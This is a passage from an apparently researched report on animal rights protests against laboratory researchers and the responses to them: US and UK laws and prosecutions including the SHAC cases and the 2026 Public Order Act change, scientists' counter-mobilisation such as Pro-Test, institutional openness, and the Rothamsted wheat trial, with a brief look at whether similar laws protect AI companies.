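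Arluke also found that people kept quiet about their doubts inside the laboratory. In all but two of 35 laboratories, newcomers entered a "closed moral universe" (Arluke 1994, *The ethical socialization of animal researchers*), where the institution had already settled the moral questions, so individuals rarely faced them. Admitting doubts was risky because it implied that something was wrong with the experiments and could give "ammunition to the enemy". If Arluke is right, the people most likely to agree with some of the movement's arguments found it harder to say so because the movement was hostile.

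The Nature polls seem to contradict this, since 94% of animal researchers in 2006 and 93% in 2011 said they felt free to discuss ethical concerns with colleagues. Laboratories may have become more open after the 1985 reforms introduced committee reviews. A poll also can't easily detect the kind of silence Arluke described, because someone who has learned to regard the moral questions as settled will truthfully say he feels free to discuss them, even if he never does.

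Colin Blakemore, the head of Britain's Medical Research Council and himself a target of attacks, thought that scientists were too cautious. He told Ainsworth that "the people who speak out don't suffer for doing so". That claim was hard to defend after the events in California. London had a firebomb at her door three months after her column, although activists had already attacked her house before she wrote it. Jentsch's daily harassment began soon after he founded his group. Neither case proves that speaking out made matters worse, but a junior scientist considering a newspaper article could reasonably have concluded that it did.

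More recent evidence, mostly from interviews, suggests that the habit of concealment has outlasted the worst attacks. FASEB's *Animal Research Activism* (2023) reports that incidents at researchers' homes had become less common and that activists relied more on social media and lobbying. But a British laboratory veterinarian interviewed for *Between animal research and animal welfare* still kept her married name off an official form because she did not want to "attract trouble to my house". She remembered people with placards outside her workplace and expected some of the imprisoned activists to be released soon.

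Managers of animal facilities disagreed about whether secrecy helped prevent protests. In *Perceptions of laboratory animal facility managers regarding institutional transparency*, one manager feared that openness would bring protesters and vandals, while another had seen less activism after a university released its assessment reports and the number of animals it used. One participant knew no one in the profession whose friend or partner "knows what they do all day".

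### Solidarity and recruitment

The attacks brought many established scientists closer together. Within weeks of Ringach's email, his colleagues in neurobiology published a letter in the Daily Bruin supporting him and his family (*Discuss, don't threaten, research*, 2006). After the attacks on London's house, the editor of Biological Psychiatry consulted his editorial board about a response. His first instinct was to "circle the wagons", according to Psychiatric News (*International Outcry Follows Attacks on Neuroscientist's Home*). A scientific society for addiction research gave London its "unqualified support" in the Los Angeles Times (*In defense of animal research*, 2007).

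This solidarity had been slow to arrive. In September 2009 Ringach and Jentsch wrote in The Journal of Neuroscience that institutions and scientists had traditionally stayed silent unless they were attacked themselves. Speaking of Research's *Scientists speak out on Journals!* (2009) quotes their demand that "scientific community" should mean more than publishing in the same journals and attending the same conferences. In the blog post *Dario L. Ringach and J. David Jentsch* (2009), an activist observed that the researchers who defended animal experiments in public were mostly those who had already been harassed. They had the least privacy left to lose, so the attacks had given the profession some of its most determined spokesmen, while most of their colleagues still had a reason to stay silent.

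Solidarity also makes honest debate harder. McLeod and Hobson-West cite earlier research that found a "siege mentality" among some British scientists, who thought that activists were attacking them and even science itself. When scientists feel attacked, a colleague who questions an experiment can look disloyal. Protesters who wanted scientists to examine their consciences had made it more awkward for them to voice their doubts.

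Solidarity helps researchers with established careers, but students can switch subjects more easily because they have invested less and have no laboratory or staff to protect. The website that published Jentsch's address also targeted undergraduates, whom its founder called "soft-bellied". One student at Florida Atlantic University changed her course of study after a barrage of emails, even though she had been working on fruit flies.

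FASEB states as fact that such pressure discourages young people from careers in science and harms morale and retention. This is plausible, but FASEB represents the researchers and gives no recruitment figures. Undark (2020) found many early-career scientists reluctant to talk about their jobs. Katharine Shapcott, who works with animals, said on its podcast that people already struggled with the work, and that "being told that you're horrible" didn't help. She was describing the strain on people who had stayed. A newer American survey by Rebecca Walker and Jill Fisher drew answers from 1,187 researchers who use vertebrates, but it was about how findings in animals carry over to medicine (UNC's *Walker, Fisher publish survey of U.S. biomedical researchers*).

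If home protests reduced recruitment, the loss should be greatest in primate research. Frankie Trull, who led an organisation that defends animal research, told Nature that activists targeted primate researchers more than anyone else. Training also takes years, few laboratories do the work, and a student who wants to study the brain can use mice instead. But American laboratories reported using more primates in 2018 than in 1985, so any loss of recruits did not stop the field from growing. Much of that growth may come from drug companies' demand for safety tests, though, and could hide a decline in the kind of university research that Ringach gave up.

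## Which laws were passed against the protesters, and whom did they reach?

Firebombing a house and threatening to kill someone were already serious crimes in Britain and the United States. Supporters of new laws mainly wanted to reach the organisers who published the addresses, and to protect the insurers, bankers and families whom activists had begun to target.

### Two American statutes

The U.S. *Animal Enterprise Protection Act of 1992* created a federal crime called "animal enterprise terrorism". Animal enterprises included laboratories, farms, zoos, circuses and rodeos. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendant had travelled between states, or used the mail or another interstate facility, to physically disrupt such an enterprise. They also had to prove that the defendant had cost it more than $10,000 by intentionally stealing, damaging or causing the loss of its property, or had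 conspired to do so. The maximum sentence was a year in prison, or ten years if someone was seriously hurt and life if someone died.

The Act did not cover a laboratory's bank or a scientist's home. A year later, Gekas (1993) told the House of Representatives in *Animal Enterprise Protection Act Amendment* that extremists were now attacking individuals, which the law "did not thoroughly cover". Kaufman (1992) reported in *Scientists Doubtful About New Law Aiming To Protect Animal Research Facilities* that scientists whose laboratories had been attacked by activists doubted the law would stop the violence. Another targeted scientist complained in NAIA's *The Animal Enterprise Protection Act* that prosecutors hardly used the law. According to OpenJurist, Congress removed the $10,000 threshold from the definition of the offence in 2002 and made the sentence depend on the amount of damage.

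The U.S. Congress' *Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act* (2006) went much further. The defendant's purpose no longer has to be physical disruption; "damaging or interfering with" the enterprise is enough. The defendant must also commit, attempt or conspire to commit one of two acts. The first is intentionally damaging property or causing its loss, and the property can now belong to anyone with "a connection to, relationship with, or transactions with" the enterprise, such as an insurer or a banker. The second is intentionally making someone reasonably fear death or serious injury, to themselves or their close family, through at least two acts such as threats, vandalism, trespass or harassment.

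The maximum sentence depends on the result:

| Result of the offence | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|
| Economic damage of $10,000 or less, no injury, and no reasonable fear of death or serious injury | 1 year |
| Damage above $10,000, or reasonable fear of death or serious injury | 5 years |
| Damage above $100,000, or substantial injury | 10 years |
| Damage above $1 million, or serious injury | 20 years |
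| Death | Life |

Economic damage includes lost profits and increased costs as well as repairs. Suppose an activist breaks a supplier's $300 window and the supplier then spends $150,000 on guards. If a court accepts that the offence caused this cost, the maximum sentence rises from one year to ten. Losses from a lawful boycott do not count if the boycott is a reaction to information about the enterprise.

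The Act also says that it does not prohibit peaceful picketing or other expression that the First Amendment protects. Congress could not have prohibited these anyway, but the clause gives judges a reason to interpret the rest of the Act narrowly. Last Chance for Animals, an advocacy group, still objected to the terrorist label and the long sentences, and complained that someone could go to prison for a year without frightening anyone or causing any economic damage. That could happen for a failed attempt or a conspiracy, but a peaceful picket that costs a company nothing is not an offence under the Act.

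### The SHAC organisers

In March 2006, eight months before the 2006 Act became law, a jury found six of SHAC's American organisers and the group itself guilty of conspiring to break the older statute. The Third Circuit federal appeals court upheld the verdicts in *United States of America v. Darius Fullmer* (2009).

Much of the evidence came from SHAC's website, where the group attributed crimes to anonymous activists and said that it stayed within the law itself. SHAC had also published the home address of Sally Dillenback there, along with the names of her children and their school. Dillenback ran the Dallas office of Marsh, Huntingdon's insurance broker. Someone then emailed her to ask how she would feel if they cut her son open and filled him with poison. She testified that the boy, aged seven, had twice picked up a kitchen knife to defend the family. The protests stopped when Marsh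 dropped Huntingdon.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected what they had published. The amendment protects even a call to break the law, unless the speaker is trying to bring about a crime that is imminent and likely. The court found that much of the website was lawful under this test. SHAC could coordinate demonstrations at employees' homes within the limits set by injunctions, report crimes that had already happened, and reprint a list of "Top 20 Terror Tactics". But the court held that SHAC had committed incitement by telling supporters when to overload companies' computers and giving them the software to do it. These attacks cost Huntingdon $400,000 in lost business and $65,000 in staff time and equipment.

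The First Amendment does not protect "true threats" either. SHAC had displayed photographs of Brian Cass after his beating, with the injuries highlighted in red, and the court thought that this told later targets what might happen to them. It also found that Lauren Gazzola, the campaign coordinator, had threatened to burn down the house of a Marsh employee in Boston. (Since 2023 the Supreme Court has required proof that a speaker at least recklessly ignored the risk that others would take the words as a threat, so a court today would have to examine her state of mind more closely.)

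The defendants had a stronger argument about Marsh, because the 1992 Act did not protect connected businesses. The judges answered that the attacks on Marsh were evidence of a plan to disrupt Huntingdon. One judge, Michael Fisher, thought the government had not proved such a conspiracy and would have reversed every defendant's conviction for it.

The ruling is hardest to defend in the case of Joshua Harper, who organised SHAC's campaign in Seattle. The court said that his own conduct had not crossed "the line of illegality" and that punishing him for his speeches alone would be unconstitutional. But it allowed the jury to treat the speeches, one of which explained how to jam a fax machine with black pages, as evidence that he had joined the conspiracy, and he was sentenced to three years. Courts have long distinguished between punishing a speech and using it as evidence, but the distinction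 would do little to reassure an activist deciding whether to give one.

The jury also convicted three of the organisers of stalking. Those three received four to six years in prison, and the other three received one to three. The stalking law protects everyone, whether or not they work with animals.

### Three tests of the 2006 Act

In February 2009 federal agents arrested four activists over protests at the homes of University of California researchers, including the one at the Santa Cruz biologist's door a year earlier. Prosecutors also linked some of them to flyers that listed researchers' addresses. In *United States v. Buddenberg*, Judge Ronald Whyte first refused to strike down the Act, but in July 2010 he dismissed the indictment because it largely repeated the words of the statute without saying what each person had done. He thought this omission especially serious because the conduct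 could be anything from a crime to constitutionally protected protest, and the defendants could not tell which actions they had to defend. Prosecutors could have filed a more detailed indictment but never did, so the court never decided when a home demonstration violates the Act.

Five activists, including Gazzola, challenged the law in 2011. They said that fear of prosecution had made them give up lawful activities, such as documenting conditions on farms. In *Blum v. Holder* (2014), the federal appeals court in Boston ruled that they had no standing to sue, because a plaintiff needs a real risk of prosecution and theirs was speculative. They did not intend to damage property or threaten anyone, and the government had told the court that the Act did not cover what they planned to do. The court also rejected the activists' broadest reading of the Act, in which causing a company to lose profits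 would itself be a crime, partly because the Act has a clause that protects expression. The activists lost, but the court's narrower interpretation would help anyone prosecuted for a peaceful picket.

*United States v. Johnson* (2017) concerned a fur farm rather than research. Kevin Johnson and Tyler Lang had released about 2,000 mink from the farm, in Illinois, and poured acid over its vehicles. They pleaded guilty but kept the right to challenge the Act. The federal appeals court in Chicago agreed with the Boston court that the Act concerns damage to physical property and does not punish lost profits alone, so it was neither too broad nor too vague. The men also argued that it was irrational to call them terrorists when they had hurt nobody. The court replied that the word "terrorism" was in the Act's title but was not part of the offence, and that Congress had a rational basis for using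 it.

Most known convictions under the 2006 Act have involved fur farms and similar businesses, not laboratories. Buddenberg went to prison under the Act in 2016 for releasing mink.

### Britain's injunctions and blackmail trials

British companies first turned to the civil courts. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997, which Parliament passed mainly to deal with stalkers, allows a judge to ban harassment by injunction, and anyone who breaks the injunction can go to prison for up to five years. Huntingdon obtained an injunction in 2003, and several of its customers followed. In the customers' case, the High Court held that the Act protected people and not companies, but it allowed managers to sue on behalf of their staff. The resulting orders kept protesters away from employees' homes and limited demonstrations at workplaces. An injunction requires a lower standard of proof than a criminal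 conviction, and some orders apply to people who have not been accused of anything.

The Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 created two offences specifically for animal research. The first is committing or threatening a crime, or a civil wrong that causes loss, with the intention of harming an animal research organisation and in a way likely to make another party break off or refuse a contract. For example, activists would commit this offence if they threatened to smash a bank manager's windows to make him close Huntingdon's account. Writing to him to say that animal testing is wrong is still legal. The second offence covers similar threats against people, including employees, students and suppliers, because of their connection with such an organisation. Each offence carries a maximum sentence of five years.

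Parliament also made it an offence to harass anyone outside their home, whatever their job, to make them change what they do. It amended the 1997 Act so that campaigners could no longer avoid it by harassing each of a company's employees only once.

On 1 May 2007, hundreds of police officers broke up SHAC's leadership in raids known as Operation Achilles. Instead of using the new offences, prosecutors charged the founders and several others with a much older one, conspiracy to blackmail. Blackmail means making an unwarranted demand with menaces, and it carries up to 14 years in prison, nearly three times the maximum for the new offences. The charge also fitted the evidence, because the activists had told companies to cut ties with Huntingdon while hoax bombs and false accusations of paedophilia arrived at managers' homes. In January 2009 a judge sentenced seven people to between four and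 11 years. Heather Nicholson got the longest sentence, and Greg Avery and Natasha Avery (formerly Taylor), who had pleaded guilty, got nine years each. More convictions followed in 2010 and 2014.

### The beagle farm and the Public Order Act

The current British dispute is about MBR Acres, a farm near Huntingdon that breeds beagles for laboratories. Activists have kept a protest camp outside it since 2021. According to the campaign group Protect the Wild (2026), Marshall BioResources owns the farm, and its customers include Labcorp, which acquired the old business of Huntingdon Life Sciences.

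The Public Order Act 2023 made it a crime to interfere with "key national infrastructure", which covered transport, oil, gas, electricity generation and newspaper printing. Ministers can add to the list by regulation, which Parliament can reject but not amend. In November 2025 the government proposed adding the life sciences sector, including drug factories, university laboratories that use animals, and breeders of laboratory animals. The Commons approved this by 301 votes to 110 in January 2026, Animal Aid reported. The Lords voted 295 to 62 against blocking it on 4 February, and the change took effect on 12 February. A protester who deliberately or recklessly disrupts such a site can now go to prison for up to 12 months.

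Parallel Parliament's *Public Order Act 2023* (2026), a transcript of the Lords debate, sets out both sides. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, argued that protests were threatening the supply of animals for medical research and so the country's readiness for another pandemic. Lord Willetts, a former science minister, added that international rules often require a drug to be tested on a rodent and another species first, and that Britain depends on very few sites for these animals. Lord Winston, a fertility doctor, described repeated death threats and a suspected bomb on his doorstep.

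The Bishop of Manchester pointed out that making death threats and throwing spikes to puncture tyres were already crimes, so the regulations had to be criminalising something else. That is a strong reply to most of the examples in the debate, but it does not answer Willetts, because a small, persistent group could cut off a laboratory's supply of dogs by blocking one gate without threatening anyone. However, Lord Kerr, a former chairman of Imperial College, said the law already covered anyone who obstructed the road outside, because roads were on the list. The police had told the government that existing powers "did not go far enough", according to a memorandum quoted in Lincolnshire County Council's *Public Order Act 2023*. The government had consulted police and industry but not animal rights groups.

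Human Rights Watch's *UK Government Seeks to Restrict Protests* (2026) called the wording vague and broad, and warned that it could also affect protests about access to medicines. Baroness Bennett, the Green peer who tried to block the regulations, said ministers had not ruled out applying them to online campaigns.

Police made the first known arrests, of two protesters, on 24 February, less than two weeks after the change. Protect the Wild says that officers released them without charge, on condition that they did not return to the protests. Bates Wells, a law firm, confirms that police used the new provision. The firm represents a campaigner from the camp and the group Lawyers for Animals, who are challenging the regulations in the High Court. The charity Animal Aid is bringing a separate challenge. The claimants in both cases argue that a laboratory is too unlike a railway or a power station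 for ministers to add it to the list. Animal Aid also argues that the consultation was unlawful, according to Landmark Chambers' *High Court Grants Permission for Judicial Review Challenge to Public Order Regulations*. The court has allowed both cases to proceed, but does not appear to have given judgment in either by early December 2026.

Juries may also limit what prosecutors can achieve against this movement. One jury cleared activists of burglary after they took beagles from MBR Acres (UK Human Rights Blog, *Activists cleared of “burglary” after rescuing beagle puppies bred for laboratory testing*, 2026). The only issue was whether the activists had acted dishonestly, and they testified that they believed the dogs were not being properly cared for.

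### Did the laws stop intimidation, or lawful protest?

The record supports prosecuting intimidation much more clearly than it supports a special law for one industry. Defenders of the laws can point to the decline of the campaigns that led to them. SHAC's American branch collapsed after its organisers were convicted, and its British parent never recovered from the 2007 arrests. But the most effective charges were stalking and blackmail, which did not depend on laws about animals. The 2006 Act also did not prevent the attacks on Edythe London, David Feldheim and David Jentsch, which all came in the two and a half years after it became law. Longer possible sentences probably matter little to people who do not expect to be caught.

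The critics' complaint about the terrorist label has some substance. Andrew Stepanian, one of the SHAC organisers, spent the last months of his three-year sentence in a federal unit that severely restricts contact with the outside world and held many prisoners from terrorism cases. The 1992 law under which he was convicted already had "terrorism" in the name of its offence, though this may not be why he was placed there.

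A chilling effect is harder to establish, because nobody seems to have counted the people who stayed at home. The *Blum* plaintiffs said they had held back, but they needed to say so to bring their case. Ellefsen's interviews are better evidence. He found that the British crackdown had discouraged some activists from lawful protest. The bail conditions at MBR Acres restricted people more directly, keeping two of them away from a protest without a conviction or even a charge. Real Media's *Silencing Animal Rights Activism*, written from the protesters' side, reports that police issued notices against megaphones and signs there months after a High Court judge had found such tactics acceptable. If that is accurate, a protester could follow the court's ruling and still get into trouble with the police.

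### Is there a similar law for AI companies?

The search for this report found no law or bill from 2025 or 2026 that protects AI companies or data centres in the way the animal enterprise statutes protect animal enterprises. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the search did not cover every bill in American state legislatures. Many states have raised the penalties for trespassing at pipelines and other "critical infrastructure" since 2017, and a longer bill of that kind could easily mention data centres.

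The existing American statutes would not help an AI company much. The 2006 Act protects only animal enterprises and those connected with them, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover AI companies. In 2008, California made it a specific offence to enter a researcher's residential property in order to interfere with academic freedom. That law is not limited to animal research, but it covers only people at universities and colleges, so it would protect a Berkeley professor who studies AI but not an OpenAI engineer.

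British ministers could act much faster. The list of key national infrastructure that Hanson read to the Lords did not include data centres. The government classified them as "critical national infrastructure" in September 2024, but that is a separate status, which concerns support during cyberattacks and outages and creates no offence for protesters. Ministers could try to add data centres to the Public Order Act's list by regulation, as they did with laboratories, and the High Court's ruling on the animal cases may decide how far that power extends. The 2005 Act also allows a minister to extend its two offences to other kinds of organisation, but only after a series of acts against them that would have been crimes under the Act if the targets had been animal laboratories. Hunger strikes and peaceful marches would not meet that condition.

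## How did scientists organise against the protesters?

Researchers and their institutions also learned to defend animal experiments in public, sometimes with marches of their own. This was counter-mobilisation, meaning organised public action by the targets of a protest and their supporters. In 1993 the sociologists James Jasper and Jane Poulsen used counter-mobilisation to help explain why two campaigns in New York, in 1976–77 and 1987–88, stopped the research that activists objected to, while a third, in 1988–89, failed.

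### Three campaigns in New York

The 1976 campaign targeted the American Museum of Natural History. Lester Aronson and his assistant, Madeline Cooper, had spent about 15 years there studying how the loss of glands, nerves or brain tissue affected the sexual behaviour of cats. Henry Spira, a high school teacher, used the Freedom of Information Act to get Aronson's grant applications. Wade (1976) reported in *Animal Rights* that activists then demonstrated at the museum almost every weekend for three months, and that protest letters rose from 400 in June to about 1,500 in August.

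Jasper and Poulsen argue that some organisations are vulnerable before a campaign starts, because they do something unpopular or are divided internally. The museum had both problems. Most people were surprised that anyone did experiments there, and a study of sex in household pets was hard to explain. Pettit (2017), in *The great cat mutilation*, adds that Aronson's department had a long history of trouble within the museum. The activists also complained about wasted taxes, at a time when research with no immediate use was becoming harder to defend. By Wade's count, 14 of the 21 articles that Aronson and his colleagues had published on the cats since 1962 had never been cited in a scientific paper.

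The museum then made what Jasper and Poulsen call blunders. It refused to let Aronson talk to the press or let reporters into his laboratory. When it gave in, the reporters found a room full of playful cats, but by then they were so suspicious that even the New York Times implied that someone had cleaned up the night before. The museum denied having a soundproof room, although the grant applications described one, meant to keep noise out. When the National Institutes of Health asked for a review of animal welfare, the museum chose reviewers with ties to the museum, including Aronson and Cooper themselves. Wade thought the charge of poor housing and feeding was groundless, so an independent panel would probably have rejected it too.

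Aronson did not try to renew his grant, and the museum soon dissolved his department. He was 66 and had been planning to retire anyway, so the campaign may have done less to end his career than the activists believed. The end of the whole department is better evidence of their success, though its earlier troubles must have made it easier to close.

Next, Trans-Species Unlimited, a Pennsylvania group, led protests against Michiko Okamoto, a pharmacologist at Cornell University's medical college who studied drug addiction in cats. Cornell reportedly told critics that the cat experiments were over, then looked dishonest when Okamoto won new federal money for them. In 1988 the university forced her to return the three-year, $530,000 grant, according to officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Medical Field Defends Use of Animals in Lab*.

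Trans-Species also campaigned against Ronald Wood of New York University, who used rats and eight macaques to study the effects of inhaling crack cocaine and solvents. In April 1989, the day before a march against him, federal officials, medical school deans and the American Medical Association held a press conference at his medical school to support him. The health secretary and the national drug policy director sent statements backing him. The organisers introduced a healthy 12-year-old girl whose brain surgeon had used cats to study pressure on the brain. They said they were supporting Wood because Cornell had given in.

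Wood's experiments continued. Jasper and Poulsen attribute this partly to the growing countermovement, which helped organisations respond effectively and avoid blunders. However, Animal People's *Research* (1994) reports that his work stopped temporarily that spring, and that a well-known primatologist resigned from the university's animal care committee over its handling of abuse allegations.

### Why a larger movement may win less

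Jasper and Poulsen concluded that many movements may become less successful as they grow, because a visible movement encourages its opponents to organise. Pettit writes that the museum's staff had seen no reason to prepare because they dismissed the activists as a relic of the Victorian age. By 1989 animal rights groups were planning 300 demonstrations and rallies in a single week, which gave everyone who ran an animal laboratory a reason to prepare. The Los Angeles Times' *Amid Protest, Yale Defends Role of Animal Research in War on Drugs* reported that Yale's medical school held its own news conference while the television host Bob Barker joined a rally outside. Individual scientists also opposed the activists. Dalton's *Waging war on the animal rights lobby* describes a 28-year-old Stanford biologist who was developing a cancer vaccine and fighting the activists who had besieged his university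 over a planned animal building.

Three campaigns are too few to separate the causes. New York was in a crack epidemic in 1989, so Wood's research was much easier to defend than a study of cats' sex lives and might have survived even without allies. But the officials' remark about Cornell is good evidence that one victory for the protesters made the next harder.

The movement did not necessarily achieve less overall. A large movement that wins five of 20 campaigns has more victories than a small one that wins both of its two. Activists can also look for targets that have not prepared. During the national protest week of 1993, many of them focused on a single researcher or laboratory instead of a whole institution, according to The Scientist's *World Laboratory Animal Liberation Week* (1993). Similarly, SHAC later targeted Huntingdon's banks, which had no experience of animal rights campaigns.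 The universities' new confidence may therefore have shifted some of the pressure onto people less able to resist it.

### Cambridge gives up and Oxford builds

In the late 1990s Cambridge University planned a primate research centre on the same road as Huntingdon Life Sciences. The local council twice refused permission. The Independent's *Cambridge research centre bid thwarted by protest fears* reports that police had advised the council, on one of those occasions, that the centre would attract demonstrations. The expectation of protests therefore delayed the project. John Prescott, the deputy prime minister, overruled the council in November 2003, but the university dropped the plan two months later.

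Cambridge blamed the cost, which had risen from £24 million to £32 million, partly because of security. The university also expected a deficit of £19 million over two years. Cost was probably part of the reason, since a university spokesman had admitted to The Independent before Prescott's decision that nobody knew how to pay for the centre. Nancy Rothwell, a physiologist who led a group of scientists concerned with animal research, wrote that the basic funding was in place, but that the university also had to consider the continuing cost of security and the effect of protests on its neighbours. Colin Blakemore of the Medical Research Council told Fazackerley (2004), in *Primate centre 'was set to fail'*, that Cambridge should never have tried to build there.

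spiked's *Monkeying around* (2004) blamed the cancellation of Cambridge's primate centre more on defensiveness among scientists and ministers than on the extremists. It pointed out that the government's own advisory committee wanted to eliminate the use of primates eventually. The centre's planners were also poorly placed to defend primate research to the public, because they had not been open about it within the university. According to The Independent's *Cambridge scraps plan for primate experiment centre*, the university's financial watchdog complained that the planners had not told it the centre would involve primates.

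SPEAK, which had opposed the Cambridge centre under another name, moved on to Oxford, where work on a new animal laboratory had begun in 2003. Activists threatened the builders' employees, and in July 2004 the main contractor left. A year later, arsonists destroyed more than 20 rowing boats in a university boathouse, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Oxford risks conflict as animal lab construction resumes* (2005). Building resumed in November 2005 after a 16-month halt, and the laboratory opened in November 2008 at a cost of £18 million, according to Dolgin's *Oxford opens animal lab*.

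Oxford's main advantage was help from the state. The High Court had granted it an injunction against the protesters, and the BBC's *See inside the Oxford animal lab* says that work restarted when the government took over the security costs, which had helped to make Cambridge abandon its centre. The government also had more reason to act by then. Pincock's *Oxford resumes building animal lab* reports that the stoppage at Oxford, six months after Cambridge withdrew, shocked British scientists, and that ministers were drafting tougher laws within months. The activists' two successes therefore helped to provoke the response that defeated them, which fits Jasper and Poulsen's argument well.

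Oxford also had an easier case to make than Cambridge, which had been asking for a new building for monkeys. Oxford wanted to move animals from older buildings into better ones, and about 98% of the animals now in its laboratory are rodents, according to the University of Oxford's *The Biomedical Sciences Building*.

### Pro-Test

On 28 January 2006 Laurie Pycroft, a 16-year-old from Swindon, came across a SPEAK demonstration in Oxford. He and two friends improvised a placard supporting the laboratory and held a counter-protest. After he wrote about it on his blog, Oxford students contacted him, and within days they had formed a group called Pro-Test. On 25 February several hundred people, perhaps as many as 1,000, marched through the city in support of animal research. Pro-Test held a second march that June.

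Two Oxford academics soon became the group's best-known speakers. Tipu Aziz, a neurosurgeon, had used monkeys to develop treatments for Parkinson's disease, and John Stein, a physiologist, studied how the brain controls movement. Both had more to lose than Pycroft, who had no laboratory that protesters could attack. Pycroft also had no career in animal research, so opponents could not accuse him of protecting his salary.

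Speaking out is safer for each person when many others do it too. Suppose, for illustration, that extremists can carry out ten attacks a year and target only people who publicly defend animal research. If 20 scientists speak out, each has a 50% chance of being attacked, but if 1,000 people do, the average risk falls to 1%. The real risk would not have been equal, because attackers would prefer a famous surgeon to a student marcher. Still, a researcher who would never have opposed SPEAK alone could reasonably join several hundred others.

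Builders had returned to the Oxford laboratory two months before Pycroft made his placard, so Pro-Test did not cause construction to resume. The injunction and the new criminal offences also came before the group. Ellefsen and Busher date the decline in animal rights activism from 2006, the year Pro-Test began, so the group may have had some effect, but the crackdown on SHAC is a much more direct explanation.

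Pro-Test probably had more influence on what scientists felt able to say. Daniel Cressey, who reported Nature's 2011 poll of biologists, said that the group had shown how to support animal research "well and safely", according to Speaking of Research's *Highlights from Nature's Q&A*. By then, several of the activists whom researchers feared most were in prison, so researchers were safer partly because of the police. Pro-Test may also have helped ministers. In May 2006 the prime minister, Tony Blair, publicly backed a petition in favour of animal research, which was easier after students had marched for the same cause. He had supported such research for years, though, and might have signed anyway.

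Tom Holder, who had worked with Pro-Test in Oxford, took the idea to the United States and founded Speaking of Research in 2008. David Jentsch's group at UCLA also took the Pro-Test name, and hundreds of people marched there in April 2009. Jentsch later wrote, in a statement published by Speaking of Research, that speaking out had helped him and other targets "to feel safer". The harassment that followed suggests that he was not much safer, but visible support may make the same danger easier to bear.

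In February 2010 the UCLA group also held a public discussion of animal research with Bruins for Animals, a law-abiding student animal rights group. Both groups wanted to show that people could argue about the subject without threats.

### From secrecy to openness

Many institutions had advised their researchers to keep a low profile. Speaking of Research argues that this silence helps the extremists, because the public hears only one side and silent scientists frighten one another. It also claims that keeping quiet rarely works once activists have chosen a target, and can make them push harder. It gives no figures, which would be hard to collect because a scientist who kept quiet and had no further trouble would seldom tell anyone.

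Aziz and Stein argued more practically in Nature in 2011 that scientists could no longer hide much by staying silent, because anyone could look up their work on Google. In the same issue, the science broadcaster Ranga Yogeshwar instead advised researchers who used animals to stay as far from the camera as they could. His advice made some sense for someone whose work on monkeys would look dreadful on television, however useful it was.

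British institutions chose to be more open about their animal research. In May 2014, 72 universities, companies, charities and other bodies signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, which Understanding Animal Research had organised. Signatories promise to be clear about when, how and why they use animals, to tell the media and the public more about their research, to create opportunities for people to find out about it, and to report on their progress every year. The concordat is not legally binding. The number of signatories later passed 120, and research organisations in other countries, including Spain, France and Germany, adopted similar agreements.

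Many signatories now publish the numbers and species of animals they use, along with photographs or films of their facilities. They have generally reported little hostile reaction, and some say that their animal technicians are prouder of their jobs. This suggests that publicity doesn't always invite attacks, but the evidence comes from institutions that chose to sign and that report on themselves. They also signed seven years after the arrests of SHAC's leaders, so their experience doesn't show what would have happened if Oxford had published films of its monkeys in 2004, when activists were threatening its builders.

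The concordat also confirmed a move towards openness that had already begun. Oxford allowed only one journalist, the BBC's Fergus Walsh, into its new laboratory in 2008, and invited him back about five years later to film it in operation.

Openness of this kind is limited because the institution decides what to show, and a mouse in a clean cage looks better on film than a macaque recovering from brain surgery. No laboratory would have volunteered the pictures from Silver Spring or Pennsylvania. Nor has openness satisfied people who think the experiments are wrong, some of whom set up a protest camp outside the beagle farm at MBR Acres. It has probably done more to help staff and journalists than to persuade committed opponents.

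### The wheat at Rothamsted

In spring 2012, scientists at Rothamsted Research, an agricultural institute north of London, sowed a field trial of genetically modified wheat. The wheat gave off a chemical that aphids release when something attacks them. In the laboratory, the smell drove aphids away and attracted tiny wasps that kill them. If it did the same in a field, farmers might be able to use less insecticide. A group called Take the Flour Back feared that the wheat would contaminate other crops and announced that it would pull up the trial on 27 May. British activists had destroyed modified crops before, so Rothamsted had to take the threat seriously.

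The scientists published an open letter and a YouTube video in which several of them, including John Pickett and Toby Bruce, appealed directly to the protesters. They explained what the wheat was for, asked the group not to destroy years of work, and offered to discuss its objections. The charity Sense About Science started a petition, which thousands of people signed.

A lone intruder did some minor damage a week before the protest. About 200 people came on the day, but police kept them away from the field and the wheat survived. The fence and the police are the obvious reasons. The video may also have discouraged some people from coming, but nobody measured this. The video succeeded most clearly with the press. Much of the coverage was about scientists pleading for their experiment, when it could easily have been about the risks of modified wheat.

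The public paid about three times as much to protect the wheat trial as to fund the research. The science cost about £732,000, while fencing cost £444,000 and other security about £1.8 million. A small research project is much more vulnerable to such costs than a weapons laboratory, even when protesters never reach the site.

In 2015 the scientists reported that the wheat had failed in the field, attracting as many aphids as ordinary wheat and no more wasps. The aphids may have got used to the constant smell, since a real alarm comes in short bursts. Cool, wet summers had also kept aphid numbers low, making an effect harder to detect. Critics could fairly say that the money had produced no useful crop, but the purpose of a field trial is to find out whether something works outside the laboratory. If the protesters had pulled up the wheat, supporters of the technology could still be claiming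 that it would have succeeded.

### Why these efforts attracted support

Aziz, Jentsch and the Rothamsted researchers appeared under their own names and talked about particular experiments. In 1976, the Museum of Natural History had instead answered detailed accusations with general statements and kept Aronson away from reporters. A named scientist can explain why an experiment needs a cat, and is harder to portray as a monster. Speaking in person is also riskier than issuing a press release, which makes the speaker's conviction more believable.

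The offer to debate at Rothamsted was useful to the scientists whatever the protesters replied. If the protesters accepted, the scientists would get a hearing, and if the protesters refused and tore up the wheat, they would look afraid of the argument. But although the scientists were willing to discuss the trial, they gave no sign that a better argument from the protesters would make them end it.

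Threats from protesters helped scientists organise the most, because scientists could then ask for something that more people could agree to. People who had doubts about genetically modified wheat could still sign a petition against destroying it, and people who were uneasy about experiments on monkeys could still march against arson. The size of such a petition or march is therefore a poor measure of support for the research.

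Break-ins and arson by other activists also hurt lawful protesters. Trans-Species Unlimited did not support violence, but its spokeswoman said she did not "shed a tear" over break-ins. Earlier in April 1989, the Animal Liberation Front had claimed responsibility for two fires at a University of Arizona laboratory, which did more than $150,000 of damage. When Wood's supporters met the press in New York later that month, they could present him as one of many researchers under attack and spend less time on whether it was right to make monkeys inhale crack in his experiments.

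## Did laboratory protests win or lose public support?

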